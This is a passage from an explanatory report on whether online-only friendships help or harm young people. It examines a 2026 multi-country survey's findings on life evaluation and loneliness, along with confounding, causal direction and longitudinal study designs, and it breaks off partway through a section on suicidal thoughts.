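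The difference is larger across the whole population because far fewer people have an online-only friend to rate. About four in ten young people have a high-quality in-person friendship, compared with about one in ten who have a high-quality online-only one.

The two percentages also come from different sets of people. If the 37% with an online-only friend rate friendships more harshly than other young people do, their online-only friendships would look worse than they are. A fairer test would use only the roughly 5,250 respondents who have both kinds of friend, and count how many rate the in-person friendship higher, how many rate the online-only one higher, and how many rate them the same.

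The gap may also depend on which kinds of support the questions cover. According to Cardiff University, the Welsh survey asked pupils whether they could talk easily to their friends and share sorrows and joys with them. Pupils can do both with a friend in another country, but that friend can't come round after an operation or lend a coat, so questions about practical help would favour in-person friends. The length of the friendship could matter too, since a 17-year-old may have known her best friend from school for ten years and her best friend from the internet for one.

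### What an online-only friend adds

*New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* reports that having an online-only friend is not associated with a comparable improvement in life evaluation. This result is adjusted for other friendships, so it compares young people who have an online-only friend with those who don't but whose other friendships are the same.

The adjusted result suggests that, among students with a good in-person friend and no mixed friendships, those who also have an online-only friend rate their lives on average about the same as those who don't, or only slightly higher.

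In its simplest form, a model that does this is an equation:

life rating = *a* + *b* × (in-person friend) + *c* × (mixed friend) + *d* × (online-only friend) + other characteristics

Each friend term is 1 for people who have that kind of friend and 0 for people who don't. The researchers estimate the letters from the data, and *d* is the expected difference between two people who match on everything else in the equation. (To take quality into account, they would use separate terms for low-, medium- and high-quality friendships.)

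So *d* describes adding an online-only friend to the friends a person already has. *b* minus *d* also shows whether someone with a single close friend is better off if that friend lives nearby, but only if a friend adds the same amount regardless of who else a person has. This is doubtful, because a first close friend probably changes someone's life more than a fifth one does.

About nine in ten people with an online-only friend also have in-person friends, so the online-only friend is usually an extra. But nearly half of the people without an in-person friend seem to have no close friend at all, so for them an in-person friend would be their first close friend. This difference alone could produce part of the contrast between the two kinds of friendship.

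Suppose that the two kinds of friend are equally good. Having either goes with a life rating one step higher than having neither, and having both adds another fifth of a step. Leaving mixed friendships aside, groups of roughly the survey's sizes would look like this:

| Close friends | Share of young people | Average life rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5.0 |
| Online-only, no in-person | 4% | 6.0 |
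| In-person, no online-only | 60% | 6.0 |
| Both | 33% | 6.2 |

Fitting the equation to these invented numbers gives an advantage of 0.56 steps for an in-person friend and 0.26 steps for an online-only friend. The in-person friend appears to be worth more than twice as much, even though both are worth the same in this example.

This can't be the whole explanation. Life ratings also rise with the quality of in-person friendships, and since 93% of young people have at least one in-person friend, most of that pattern must come from this group.

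The published comparison is also a little uneven, because it sets in-person friendships of medium or high quality against online-only friendships of any quality. Comparing only high-quality friendships of both kinds might narrow the gap but probably wouldn't close it, because Век describes the link between quality and life evaluation as much weaker for online-only friendships.

Gault writes that stronger friendships made people happier "no matter how the connection was made", which is hard to reconcile with this. He may be generalising from a weak positive link for online-only friendships, or from a result for mixed friendships.

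### Why no detected gain is neither harm nor proof of no effect

Every estimate of this kind comes with a range of uncertainty, and "no comparable improvement" is compatible with several. Suppose that a good in-person friendship goes with a life rating 0.8 steps higher. The result for an online-only friend could be any of these:

| Estimate | Likely range | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 steps | 0.1 to 0.3 | A real but smaller advantage |
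| 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | Little or no difference on average |
| +0.2 steps | −0.3 to 0.7 | Too uncertain to tell |
| −0.3 steps | −0.4 to −0.2 | Lower life ratings |

Only the last of these would suggest harm. The researchers would probably have reported such a result prominently, as they did the finding that people who often scroll short videos rate their lives lower.

The sample is also large enough that the estimate for all 16 countries together is unlikely to be too uncertain to show a meaningful difference. If life ratings have a standard deviation of about two steps, comparing the 5,890 respondents who have an online-only friend with the 10,035 who don't gives a margin of error of about 0.06 steps under simple random sampling. Weighting and adjustment might double or triple that, but a gain of half a step would still be detectable. The average advantage is therefore probably small or close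 to zero.

Some young people could benefit from online-only friends even if the average difference in life ratings is close to zero. If these friends raised the ratings of some young people by half a step and lowered those of an equal number by half a step, the average difference would be zero. A real benefit could also disappear from the comparison if unhappier young people are more likely to make such friends in the first place.

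The ladder is also an imprecise measure for this purpose, because the question covers a person's whole life. Someone who spends three evenings a week discussing a favourite series with a friend in Brazil may enjoy those evenings a great deal and still choose the same step she would have chosen without them.

### Who counts as doing best

People with a good in-person friendship have about twice the odds of being in the group doing best, but Век doesn't define that group. It may be the group Gallup calls "thriving". *Life Ratings of Young Adults Down 20 Points Since 2010* (Witters, 2026) uses this label and reports that the share of American adults under 30 who are thriving has fallen 20 points from its 2010 high.

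Gallup normally counts people as thriving if they rate their present life at seven or higher and the life they expect in five years at eight or higher. If the friendship researchers used the same rule, the doubled odds partly reflect optimism. A student who is content now but rates her future below eight because she dreads the job market would not count as thriving, even if she has good friends.

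A cut-off also hides how far apart people are, because a rise from step six to step seven can move someone into the group, but a larger rise from step two to step six can't. If ratings follow a bell curve and typically vary by two steps, doubled odds correspond roughly to an average difference of a little under one step. That is substantial, but much smaller than the 3.4-point gap between young people with the best and worst combinations of family finances, safety and care.

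The comparison group is also unclear. Век describes it as young people who had no such close friendship, which could mean those with poor in-person friendships or those with no in-person friend. Only about 1,100 respondents have no in-person friend. If they are the comparison group, the doubled odds partly measure the difference between having friends and having none.

Press accounts don't give the corresponding odds for a good online-only friendship, so "twice the odds" doesn't measure how much better in-person friendships are than online-only ones.

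### Wanting more time in person

Век reports that 68% of young people with close online friends want more time with friends in real life. Some of them may want to meet friends they know only online, such as teammates who live in other countries. If "online friends" includes mixed friendships here, others may miss old friends who have moved away.

Without the same figure for young people who have no online friends, we also cannot tell whether those with online friends get less face-to-face company than their peers or want more of it.

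Even so, the figure suggests that young people who make friends online have not lost interest in meeting people in person. They also have some reason to want more time in person. *Spending in‑person time with friends is the biggest predictor* (Prichard, 2026) reports that time spent with friends in person was a better predictor of whether college students were flourishing than exercise, sleep or avoiding alcohol. Students who feel well probably go out more, so time with friends may not explain the whole link.

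The overlap between the two kinds of friend fits the researchers' view that digital contact mostly supplements in-person friendship, but it doesn't show that online-only friends provide something that in-person friends don't. If they did, people with both might rate their lives noticeably higher than people with equally good in-person friendships alone, but the adjusted result shows no gain as large as the one associated with good in-person friendships. Online-only friends may still provide things that barely affect a life rating, such as somebody to practise Japanese with.

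### Friendships that are online, offline or both

According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, young people's friendship networks can be exclusively online, exclusively offline or overlapping, and very few studies have tried to distinguish between them. The 2026 survey is unusual in making a similar distinction, and it does so for nearly 16,000 people.

The magazine, however, classifies people by their whole circle of friends, while the survey classifies individual friendships. If the survey's respondents were sorted by their whole circle, at most 4% would be in the exclusively online category. Hardly anyone would be exclusively offline in the strict sense, because friends who see each other at school usually message each other too.

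An "in-person" friendship in the survey may therefore involve hours of online contact every week. The survey compares friendships that include regular meetings with friendships that include none, so it can't show that messaging a friend is bad for anyone. The Welsh study found higher wellbeing among pupils who often talked online with friends they already had.

The World Happiness Report (2026), an annual publication on life satisfaction that draws partly on Gallup's polling, found that young people who use the internet to communicate tend to be more satisfied with their lives, except at very high levels of use. Век reports that in the Gallup and Digital Wellness Lab survey, however, talking to people online had no noticeable link with life evaluation. The two studies may have counted different activities as communication. An hour of messaging a best friend and an hour of arguing with strangers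 would both count as talking to people online, and combining them could hide a benefit from talking with friends.

The World Happiness Report also found lower life evaluations among young people who play more games online. Young people commonly make online-only friends through games. If gaming itself is associated with lower ratings and the researchers did not adjust for it, the friendships could look less beneficial than they are.

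### Where a friendship starts and where it goes

In a chapter published by the OECD, the sociologist Gustavo Mesch also holds that online ties supplement face-to-face ones. He argues that whether a friendship forms online or offline matters less than whether it moves on to phone calls and meeting in person, which carry richer verbal and non-verbal cues than text. For example, a friend who types "I'm fine" may sound upset on the phone or look upset in person.

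The survey's three kinds of friendship don't line up neatly with this argument. Zazoom's *L’amicizia ai tempi dei social* (2026), which carries an Italian news agency's story, describes the in-person kind as friendships kept up mainly in person, so it could include some that began online. Sorting friendships by both their beginning and their present state gives five possibilities:

| Where it began | How the friends keep in touch now | Kind of friendship in the survey |
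|---|---|---|
| In person | Mainly in person | In-person |
| In person | Mainly online | Mixed |
| Online | Mainly in person | In-person |
| Online | Mainly online, with occasional meetings | No definition fits |
| Online | Entirely online | Online-only |

The survey can't test Mesch's argument, which would require comparing online-formed friendships that led to meetings with those that didn't. It puts friendships that began online and are now kept up in person in the same category as friendships between classmates. Friendships that began online and involve only occasional meetings have no obvious category, so respondents presumably chose whichever description seemed closest. These friendships may be fairly common, since McClain found that most Americans with friends from the internet have met them in person.

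Mixed friendships begin in person and move online, the reverse of the friendships Mesch has in mind. If they went with life ratings as low as online-only friendships do, how friends keep in touch now would seem to matter more than where they met, as Mesch argues. If the ratings were as high as for in-person friendships, starting in person would seem to matter a great deal. Mesch could fairly reply that these friends had years of rich contact before one of them moved away.

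The published results fit his argument only loosely. Friendships with regular in-person meetings do better than friendships with none, but most of the friendships with meetings probably also began in person, so the survey can't separate the effect of how friends met from the effect of continuing to meet.

Comparing online-only friends who talk by phone or video with those who only type would be a cleaner test of Mesch's claim. The online-only category includes both groups. If Mesch is right, the friends who talk should rate their friendships higher, even though none of them have met in person. Examples should be easy to find, since many gamers talk over headsets from the first evening.

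His argument could also explain the low ratings of online-only friendships. Suppose 41 of 100 friendships that began online are high in quality, the same share as for in-person friendships in the survey. Good friends are more likely to make the effort to meet, so suppose 24 of these 41 pairs start seeing each other regularly, along with 11 of the other 59. Those 35 friendships are then no longer online-only. Of the 65 that remain, 17 are high in quality, or 26%, which is the survey's figure for online-only friendships. These numbers were chosen to match the survey, and nobody knows how many such friendships really lead to meetings. But if good ones do so about three times as often as the rest, that alone could produce the whole gap in ratings, even if friendships that begin online are just as good as any others.

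## Do online-only friendships make young people lonely, or do lonely young people seek them?

The evidence does not settle which causes which, and both could be true. Loneliness may lead young people to look for friends online, time online may make them lonely by crowding out time with friends nearby, or something else, such as an unhappy home, may cause both the loneliness and the online friendships. The 2026 survey gives good reason to take a shared cause seriously. Studies that follow the same people over time offer some support for the other two explanations, but they mostly measure general internet or social media use, not online-only friendships.

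The difference in loneliness that needs explaining is not huge. *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* (Neto, 2026), an article on a Portuguese technology site, gives percentages that other coverage leaves out. The share of young people reporting high loneliness falls from 32% to 21% as the quality of their in-person friendships rises. For online-only friendships, it is 33%, 32% and 33% across the three levels of quality.

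As a rough comparison, if 41% of young people with an in-person friend rate the friendship highly, and 21% of that group and at most 32% of the rest are very lonely, then at most 28% of all those with an in-person friend are very lonely. The figure for those with an online-only friend is about 33%, at least five percentage points higher. These percentages are unadjusted, so any difference between the two groups could explain the gap.

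### Seeking, displacement and a common cause

A boy who has just changed schools and eats lunch alone might join a chat server for fans of a game and make a friend there. He was lonely before the friendship and sought it for that reason, and he may be less lonely afterwards.

In displacement, the online-only friendship comes first and leads to loneliness. For example, a girl with plenty of friends at school meets someone online, starts talking with her every evening, and turns down invitations until they stop coming. She becomes lonely because she sees less of her friends nearby. Someone who talks with an online-only friend only at one in the morning, when everybody else is asleep, doesn't lose time with other people this way, though she may sleep less.

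Loneliness and online-only friendships may have a common cause, with neither leading to the other. For example, a teenager whose parents fight may not want to bring classmates home. He spends more time in his room, where he makes friends online, and the fighting makes him lonely. If conflict at home explained the whole link, then among teenagers from similar homes, those with online-only friends would be no lonelier than those without.

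| | Seeking | Displacement | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes first | Loneliness | Time with online-only friends | The shared cause |
| Time with friends nearby | Often low already | Falls after the online-only friendship begins | May be low because of the shared cause |
| If the online-only friendship ended | Loneliness stays the same or rises | Loneliness falls, if time in person recovers | Loneliness stays the same |

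The explanations can also combine. A lonely boy who finds company online may stop trying to meet people at school, which makes him lonelier.

Online friendships could displace time with in-person friends without ending those friendships, so the finding that 93% of young people have an in-person friend is weak evidence against displacement. Two boys who used to meet four times a week and now meet once would both still count as having an in-person friend.

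### Why a survey taken once cannot separate them

An invented group of 1,000 young people, with figures close to the survey's, shows the problem.

| | People | Lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Has an online-only friend | 360 | 120 (33%) |
| Has no online-only friend | 640 | 150 (23%) |

Lonely young people seeking online-only friends could produce this table, even if the friendships reduce loneliness and never cause it. At the start, 300 of the 1,000 are lonely. Half of them find an online-only friend, compared with 210 of the 700 who are not lonely. These friendships then end the loneliness of 30 people. That leaves 120 lonely people among the 360 with an online-only friend (33%), and 150 among the other 640 (23%).

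Displacement could also produce the same final counts. In this example, 234 people are lonely at the start, and they are as likely as anyone else to make friends online. Of the 360 people who do, 84 are already lonely and another 36 become lonely because they stop seeing friends nearby, for a total of 120.

A common cause could also explain the difference. Suppose 300 of the young people live in unhappy homes, where about half are lonely and 60% have an online-only friend. Among the other 700, about 18% are lonely and 26% have an online-only friend. Within each kind of home, young people with online-only friends are just as likely to be lonely as those without. Across both groups combined, however, 33% of those with online-only friends are lonely, compared with 23% of those without, the same figures as before.

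Parents who ended these friendships would make 30 people lonely again in the first case, might help 36 in the second, and would change nothing in the third. No analysis of the four numbers in the table can show which parents are right to worry. If the survey had also included questions about home life, its data could at least identify the third case.

Some questions in a single survey do establish which came first. Six in ten respondents said they often or always scroll when they feel lonely, so the loneliness came before the scrolling by definition. Lonely young people do turn to their phones, then, but scrolling through videos is not the same as looking for a friend. Researchers could also ask people whether they were lonely before they met their online-only friend, although someone who now values the friendship may remember the time before it as lonelier than it was.

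The flat pattern across levels of friendship quality also offers weak evidence. If online-only friendships relieved a lot of loneliness, people with good ones should be less lonely than people with poor ones, unless the loneliest people also put the most effort into them. If displacement were strong, good online-only friendships might even go with more loneliness, because people presumably spend more evenings on them. A common cause fits the flat pattern most easily, since a boy who is lonely because of his home may stay lonely however good his online friend is. But the pattern could also be flat because the benefit of closeness and the harm from lost time cancel out.

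### Money, safety and adults to trust

Hardship at home could be a common cause only if it is associated with both online-only friendship and lower wellbeing. The survey clearly links it to lower wellbeing. Life evaluation differs by 3.4 points between young people with the best and worst combinations of money, safety and care at home, a larger gap than any in the coverage of friendship. Evidence is missing on whether young people in poor or unsafe homes are more likely to have an online-only friend.

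Even a modest difference in circumstances between young people with and without online-only friends could distort the comparison. Suppose everyone were in either the best or the worst of these circumstances, and 30% of those with an online-only friend were in the worst, compared with 20% of those without. The group with online-only friends would then rate their lives 0.34 steps lower on average, a tenth of the 3.4-step gap between best and worst, even if the friendships made no difference. If having an online-only friend actually raised ratings by a third of a step, the comparison would show almost no benefit. Most people are between these extremes, so the true distortion would probably be smaller.

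Part of the 3.4 points may reflect respondents' outlook. Век notes that the money question concerned how well respondents felt their family was coping, rather than income alone. An unhappy 17-year-old might judge her family's finances, her parents and her own life more harshly than her brother would.

The survey report also links higher life evaluations to some less dramatic circumstances, including regular group activities in person and feeling safe when walking alone after dark. Lacking either could plausibly lead a young person to make friends online. A girl who cannot safely walk home from a friend's house in winter may spend those evenings talking to someone in another country. If she rates her life poorly, the cause might be her unsafe neighbourhood, which keeping her offline would not change.

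Having no close friend of any kind is most clearly associated with having no trusted adult outside the family, even when comparing young people who get on equally well with their parents. This suggests that something beyond the home affects whether a young person has friends at all. But the result cannot explain why those with online-only friends are lonelier, because young people with no close friends have no online-only friends either.

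Neto puts the share of young people with none of the three kinds of friendship at fewer than one in 20. The existence of this group counts a little against the idea that isolated young people can simply find company on the internet. If loneliness reliably led to online-only friendships, hardly anyone who has internet access and wants friends would be in this group. Perhaps whatever makes it hard to approach a teacher or a coach also makes it hard to approach a stranger online. The Digital Wellness Lab's 2025 survey of American teenagers is consistent with this.

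How the researchers did the survey can also create a common cause. Neto identifies the two countries with face-to-face interviews as Kenya and South Africa. Young people there may have fewer online-only friends because fewer of them have good internet access, and they may also be less willing to admit loneliness to an interviewer. If both are true, pooling all 16 countries would make people with online-only friends look lonelier.

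Combining countries with different rates of loneliness and online-only friendship would probably explain only a little of the difference. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 people per country, 40% of people in the 14 online countries have an online-only friend and 30% are lonely. In the other two countries, 20% have an online-only friend and 15% are lonely. Within each country, loneliness is equally common among people with and without an online-only friend. In the pooled sample, 29.0% of people with an online-only friend would be lonely, compared with 27.6% of the rest. Comparing people only within their own country would remove this gap.

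### Digital attachment

The measure of digital attachment combines hours on a favourite platform, going online in bed and feeling lost without a phone. Among young people with very high attachment, 42% were lonely, compared with 20% of those with low attachment. Symptoms of moderate or severe anxiety or depression were also more common in the very high group (51%) than in the low group (23%).

The measure mixes possible causes of loneliness with possible results of it. Hours on a platform could displace time with friends. But going online in bed may be a symptom, because a lonely or anxious person may lie awake and pick up the phone. Feeling lost without a phone is even closer to anxiety, and it may also mean that the person's friends are online. Separate results for the three parts would be more informative than the total. If loneliness were associated with night-time use and feeling lost,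 but not with hours, displacement would look much less likely.

Comparing the two ends of the scale also makes the link look stronger than it is for most people, who fall in between. Even at its strongest, the link could not explain the loneliness of young people with online-only friends on its own. If everybody had either very high or low attachment, the share with very high attachment would have to be about 23 percentage points larger among people with online-only friends to produce a five-point gap in loneliness.

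Whether the researchers should adjust for digital attachment depends on whether it came before the online-only friendships, because attachment may be one of the ways such friendships do harm. If a boy stays up late to talk with a friend in California, and tiredness then makes him withdraw from his classmates, comparing him only with other boys who stay up late would remove the harm the researchers are looking for. If he already stayed up late before he had the friend, the adjustment would be right. A survey taken once does not record which came first.

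Век also reports no link between watching long videos and lower wellbeing. If displacement were the main problem, we would expect one, because an evening of long videos takes as much time from seeing friends as an evening of short ones. Buying and selling, and making and posting content, went with slightly higher life evaluations. These results concern life evaluation, not loneliness, and how often people do something is only a rough guide to how long they spend on it. Still, they suggest that what young people do online matters more than the time it takes from other things.

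### What the friendship analysis adjusted for

The researchers adjusted for different factors in different analyses, so a factor they accounted for in one may be missing from another.

| Result | Differences taken into account, according to press accounts |
|---|---|
| Life evaluation and online-only friendship | Other kinds of friendship |
| Life evaluation and home circumstances | Other characteristics and digital habits |
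| Life evaluation and short videos | Age, sex, country and other factors |
| Having no close friend and having no trusted adult | Country, gender, age, how urban the area is, caregiver relationship |
| Loneliness and friendship quality | None named |
| Loneliness and digital attachment | None named |

*New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* lists only other kinds of friendship as controls in the analysis of online-only friendships. The researchers also asked about money, safety and caregivers. It would be odd to leave such strong predictors out of the model, but no press account confirms that they were included. The comparison of loneliness across levels of friendship quality appears to be unadjusted.

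The near-zero result for life evaluation is more convincing if the researchers included home circumstances in their model, because then neither poverty nor an unsafe home could be hiding a benefit. Otherwise, they could easily have missed a modest one. Publishing the result for online-only friendships with and without these factors would show how much they matter. If including them raised the estimate from zero to a gain of 0.3 steps, for example, home circumstances would have been masking a benefit. If the estimate barely moved, any common cause would have to be something the survey did not measure, such as shyness.

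### Studies that follow the same people

A study that follows the same people over time can at least show whether loneliness or online contact changed first. Few studies look at online-only friendships separately, so most of the long-term evidence is about the internet or social media as a whole.

The classic study, *Internet Paradox* (1998) by Robert Kraut and colleagues, followed 169 people in 73 American households through their first one to two years online, when home internet was new. Those who used the internet more talked less with their families, saw their social circles shrink slightly and became somewhat lonelier, much as displacement would predict. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) reported that most of the harm had faded after three years among 208 people from the same project. In a newer group of 406 people, internet use generally went with better outcomes, especially for outgoing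 people and those with plenty of support.

The best recent evidence that influence runs both ways comes from adults. In *The Epidemic of Loneliness* (2024), James Roberts and colleagues used nine years of data on nearly 7,000 Dutch adults. People who used social media more became lonelier over time, whether they mainly browsed or posted and talked to others, and lonelier people went on to use it more. Seeking and something like displacement may therefore reinforce each other. But most adults use social media largely to keep up with people they already know, so the study is weak evidence about teenagers with close friends they have never met.

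A study of teenagers gave less support to displacement, the idea that online contact leads to loneliness by reducing time in person. Hales's *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem* reports on 653 teenagers over three years. Early social media use was not associated with less time with friends, and among girls it was associated with higher self-esteem. If online contact does not reduce time in person, displacement cannot explain the loneliness.

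A sample of 653 is large enough to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.11 or more, on a scale where 0 is no link and 1 is a perfect one. A correlation of 0.11 would account for only about 1% of the differences between teenagers in time spent with friends, so the study would probably have found a large displacement effect but could have missed a very small one. It could also have missed displacement that affects only a minority. If most teenagers use social media to arrange to meet their classmates, and a few use it to talk with strangers instead of meeting anyone, the average effect could be zero even though those few spend much less time with other people in person.

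The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* has evidence that better supports displacement. Very socially active people experience more of the negative effects of internet use, which its researchers consider consistent with online contact replacing offline connections. The reasoning is that the internet can only displace a social life that people already have.

Kraut and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the late 1990s, when outgoing people gained the most from going online. The Wellbeing Research Centre's explanation could reconcile the two findings. It holds that internet use is beneficial when few of a person's peers use social media, and becomes increasingly harmful as more of them do. In 1998 an outgoing person could add email to a full social life, because her friends still went out. If all her friends now spend their evenings online, she may have nobody to go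 out with, even if she logs off herself.

Displacement of this kind would be very hard to see in the 2026 survey. If a whole class stopped meeting in the park, pupils without online-only friends would lose as much company as pupils with them. Both groups would be lonelier than they might have been, but comparing them would show no difference.

National trends can reveal a shared loss like that, but they can't show what caused it. The OECD's 2025 review, *Social Connections and Loneliness in OECD Countries*, found that people in European member countries were meeting friends and family in person less often than in 2006, while contact by phone and internet had become more frequent. Digital contact could have replaced meeting in person, or people may have had less time or money for going out and made up for it by messaging. The trend also covers adults of all ages and mostly reflects contact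 with people they already know, so it is weak evidence about friendships between people who have never met.

The idea that online contact displaces time in person looks like the weakest explanation for the loneliness of young people with online-only friends, though perhaps not for a wider decline in the time young people spend together. The idea that lonely young people seek online friends has better support, as one direction of a two-way link. But The White Hatter noted that lonely teenagers report about as much digital connection as others, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that loneliness drives large numbers of them online.

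### A study that would separate them

The obvious next step is to recruit several thousand 13- and 14-year-olds, before many of them have formed close online-only friendships, and question them every few months until they are 18. Each time, they would report how lonely they feel, how many hours they spend with each close friend in person and online, and whether any friendships have begun or ended. In its simplest form, the analysis would use two equations:

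loneliness next time = *a* × (loneliness now) + *b* × (hours with online-only friends now)

hours with online-only friends next time = *c* × (those hours now) + *d* × (loneliness now)

A positive *d* would support seeking, because loneliness would come before more time with online-only friends. A positive *b* would support displacement if time with nearby friends fell in the meantime. If *b* were positive but time in person held steady, online-only friendships might be causing loneliness in some other way, perhaps through quarrels or disappointment.

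Shy teenagers could still be lonelier than average and have more online-only friends than average in every survey, which would make both numbers positive. The researchers would therefore need to compare each person with their own usual level, for example by checking whether a girl who is lonelier than usual for her in March spends more time than usual with online-only friends by June. This removes the influence of things that stay the same, such as temperament, but not of things that change, such as moving house or a divorce, so the questionnaire would have to record those as well.

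The study would need a large sample because few people start an online-only friendship in any given year. If one in ten did, a sample the size of Hales's would include about 65 such people each year, and a sample of 5,000 would include 500. The study would also have to keep following each friendship after the friends met in person, or it would lose many of those that had gone well.

The Gallup and Digital Wellness Lab project will continue with a closer look at young people's experiences, with results expected in early 2027. Detailed interviews could help establish whether loneliness or online-only friendships came first in individual lives, but only measuring the same people repeatedly would show how common each order is.

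An experiment would also deal with changing circumstances. Researchers can't assign a teenager a close friend, but they could offer a random half of volunteers a place in a well-run online community for people their age with a shared interest. Because the offer would be random, the two halves would start out, on average, with equally happy homes and equal loneliness. If 40% of those with the offer made an online-only friend within six months, compared with 10% of the others, the offer would have led 30% of the group to make such a friend. If the offer reduced loneliness by an average of three points across everyone who received it, it would have reduced loneliness by about ten points among those who made a friend because of it, assuming that the community helped in no other way.

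Detecting that three-point fall reliably, from 30% to 27%, would take about 3,500 young people in each half. A second experiment could offer places in a weekly local club instead, to test whether loneliness drives young people to look for friends online. If it does, those who become less lonely through the club should later start fewer online-only friendships, though researchers would have to check that they were not simply too busy to start them.

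## For whom do online-only friendships help?

The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from young teenagers whose in-person friendships are under strain. Among them, having an online-only friend was associated with a decline in suicidal thoughts. The evidence on lonely and socially anxious young people is weaker and mostly concerns friends who have met in person. LGBTQ people use the internet to find company more than others do, but this doesn't show how much they benefit from it. Teenagers who confide a lot in online-only friends seem to become slightly more depressed.

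### Social compensation and "rich get richer"

According to the social compensation hypothesis, people who lack company offline gain the most from online friends. The "rich get richer" hypothesis predicts that people who already have plenty of friends gain the most, because the confidence and social skills that won them those friends also help them online.

A boy with no in-person friend and a popular classmate might each make a friend through an online chess club. If the social compensation hypothesis is right, the boy gains more, because he now has somebody to tell about his day, while his classmate already had six such people. If the rich-get-richer hypothesis is right, the classmate gains more, because she knows how to turn a chat about chess openings into a friendship. The boy's new friendship may stay shallow or end, leaving him about as lonely as before.

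*Contemporary friendships and social vulnerability among youth*, by Scott, Stuart and Barber, describes social compensation as people who struggle to make close friends in person turning to the internet, where they can better meet their need for connection. This combines two claims, that such people look for friends online and that doing so helps them. The first could be true without the second, since someone could spend every evening looking for friends online and gain nothing from it.

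In 2025, the Digital Wellness Lab found that teenagers with the most support offline also felt the most belonging online. This is often read as evidence that the "rich get richer," but it measures how much belonging they had, not how much they gained. If the internet raised a popular girl's sense of belonging from 8 to 8.5 out of 10 and an isolated boy's from 2 to 4, she would still feel more belonging than he did, even though he had gained four times as much. Kraut and colleagues' second study is better evidence because it followed people over time. It found that outgoing people gained more from using the internet, but it was done around 2000 and covered internet use in general.

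### What the average in the 2026 survey could hide

Press accounts of the Gallup and Digital Wellness Lab report give no separate results for socially anxious, suicidal, LGBTQ or gaming respondents. Gault says the researchers accounted for gender and age in one analysis, but that doesn't show whether the result differs between girls and boys.

An overall average can hide a large benefit to a small group. In the typical country, about 33% of young people have both online-only and in-person friends, and at most 4% have online-only friends but no in-person friends. The table shows three invented sets of gains in life evaluation, in steps on the ladder.

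| | Gain for the 33% with both | Gain for the 4% with no in-person friend | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social compensation | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Rich get richer | 0.12 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Social compensation, with a small loss for everyone else | −0.12 | 1 | 0.00 |

A gain of a full step, limited to people with no one nearby, would matter a great deal to them but raise the average by only about a tenth of a step. A trivial gain for everyone else instead would produce the same average. The last row shows no benefit.

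The survey's data could separate these cases. About 640 respondents have digital friends but no in-person friend, and roughly 480 seem to have no close friend at all. If life ratings have a standard deviation of about two steps, the margin of error on the difference between these groups would be about 0.24 steps under simple random sampling. Even if weighting tripled that margin, a difference of a full step would exceed it. Researchers would then need to make the same comparison among people with in-person friends, to see whether having an online-only friend goes with a smaller advantage for them. People with no friends may be shyer or less well to begin with, so these comparisons wouldn't prove that the friendships help, but they would be far more informative than a single average.

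They could also compare respondents with many and few symptoms of anxiety or depression, since they asked everyone about these.

### Socially anxious and lonely students

Social anxiety is the fear of how other people will judge you when you meet or talk to them. Online, a socially anxious person can spend ten minutes on a reply, and nobody sees her blush. *Transformation of Adolescent Peer Relations in the Social Media Context* (Nesi, Choukas-Bradley and Prinstein, 2018) offers a framework for how features like these change teenagers' friendships.

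Scott and colleagues surveyed 687 students aged 17 to 25 at an Australian university in 2019 and 2020. They reported which of four kinds of close friend they had, how often they were in touch (from 1, less than monthly, to 7, several times a day) and how good the friendships were (from 1 to 5).

| Kind of close friend | Students who have one | Average contact | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
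| Met in person, also in touch online | 96% | 4.91 | 4.51 |
| Met online, later met in person | 32% | 3.36 | 4.09 |
| Met in person, not in touch online | 60% | 2.81 | 3.84 |
| Online-only | 23% | 3.52 | 3.76 |

The researchers compared two kinds of friendship using students who had both, so harsh and generous raters couldn't distort the result. Students rated online-only friendships about as highly as friendships with no online contact. They gave the highest ratings to friendships with both online and in-person contact. Friendships that began online and later included meeting in person also scored higher than online-only ones, which fits the idea that better online friendships tend to lead to a meeting.

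The analysis of loneliness and social anxiety covered students who had friends they had met in person and also talked with online. The researchers grouped these students by where they spent most of their time with those friends. Among students who spent it mainly in person, or equally in person and online, lonelier students had noticeably poorer friendships. Among those who spent it mainly online, the link between loneliness and friendship quality was weak and not statistically significant.

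| Main place of contact | Students | Loneliness and friendship quality | Social anxiety and friendship quality, all paths added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 178 | −0.12 | −0.34 |
| Equally online and in person | 350 | −0.42 | −0.21 |
| In person | 129 | −0.39 | −0.39 |

A figure of −0.42 means that a student one standard deviation lonelier than another tends to have friendships 0.42 standard deviations lower in quality. Scott and colleagues suggest that online contact may protect lonely students' friendships from the damage that loneliness does elsewhere.

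The result is less encouraging for social anxiety. In the study's model, anxiety can go with poorer friendships directly, or through more loneliness or less contact. The last column shows the total across these paths, found by multiplying the published figures along each path and adding the results. The totals are rough, but they give no evidence that anxious students who mostly talk with friends online avoid poorer friendships. Anxiety and loneliness are also closely correlated (0.65), so they are hard to separate in a sample of 178 people.

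In both Scott and colleagues' study and the 2026 survey, loneliness was nearly unrelated to friendship quality when contact was mainly or entirely online. In the 2026 survey, young people with good online-only friendships were about as lonely as those with poor ones. Scott and colleagues take this result as good news because lonely students' friendships don't suffer, while coverage of the 2026 survey treats it as bad news because good online-only friendships don't seem to reduce loneliness. The data fit both readings, because a correlation doesn't show whether loneliness affects friendship quality or the reverse.

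The Australian analysis doesn't isolate online-only friendships. Students rated their close friends as a whole, which could include online-only friends, but the researchers grouped the students by how they kept up with friends they had first met in person. The result therefore applies more to mixed friendships. A student who finds it easy to message an old school friend may find it much harder to befriend a stranger. Students who prefer talking online may also differ from the others in ways the survey didn't measure.

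Scott and colleagues cite earlier studies with mixed results for socially anxious people. Indian and Grieve found in 2014 that those who got more support through Facebook had higher wellbeing, even after accounting for offline support. But Weidman and colleagues found in 2012 that those who used the internet as an alternative to meeting people tended to be more depressed. Scott and colleagues advise vulnerable young people to use online contact alongside meeting in person rather than instead of it.

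### Thoughts of suicide and depression

Massing-Schaffer, Nesi and colleagues (2020), in *Adolescent Peer Experiences and Prospective Suicidal Ideation*, questioned 630 adolescents aged 10 to 14, then questioned them again a year later. They wanted to know whether online-only friends protect adolescents who have trouble with their peers, such as stressful friendships or exclusion by classmates. Among adolescents with more stressful offline friendships, suicidal thoughts declined in those who had at least one online-only friend, compared with those who had none.

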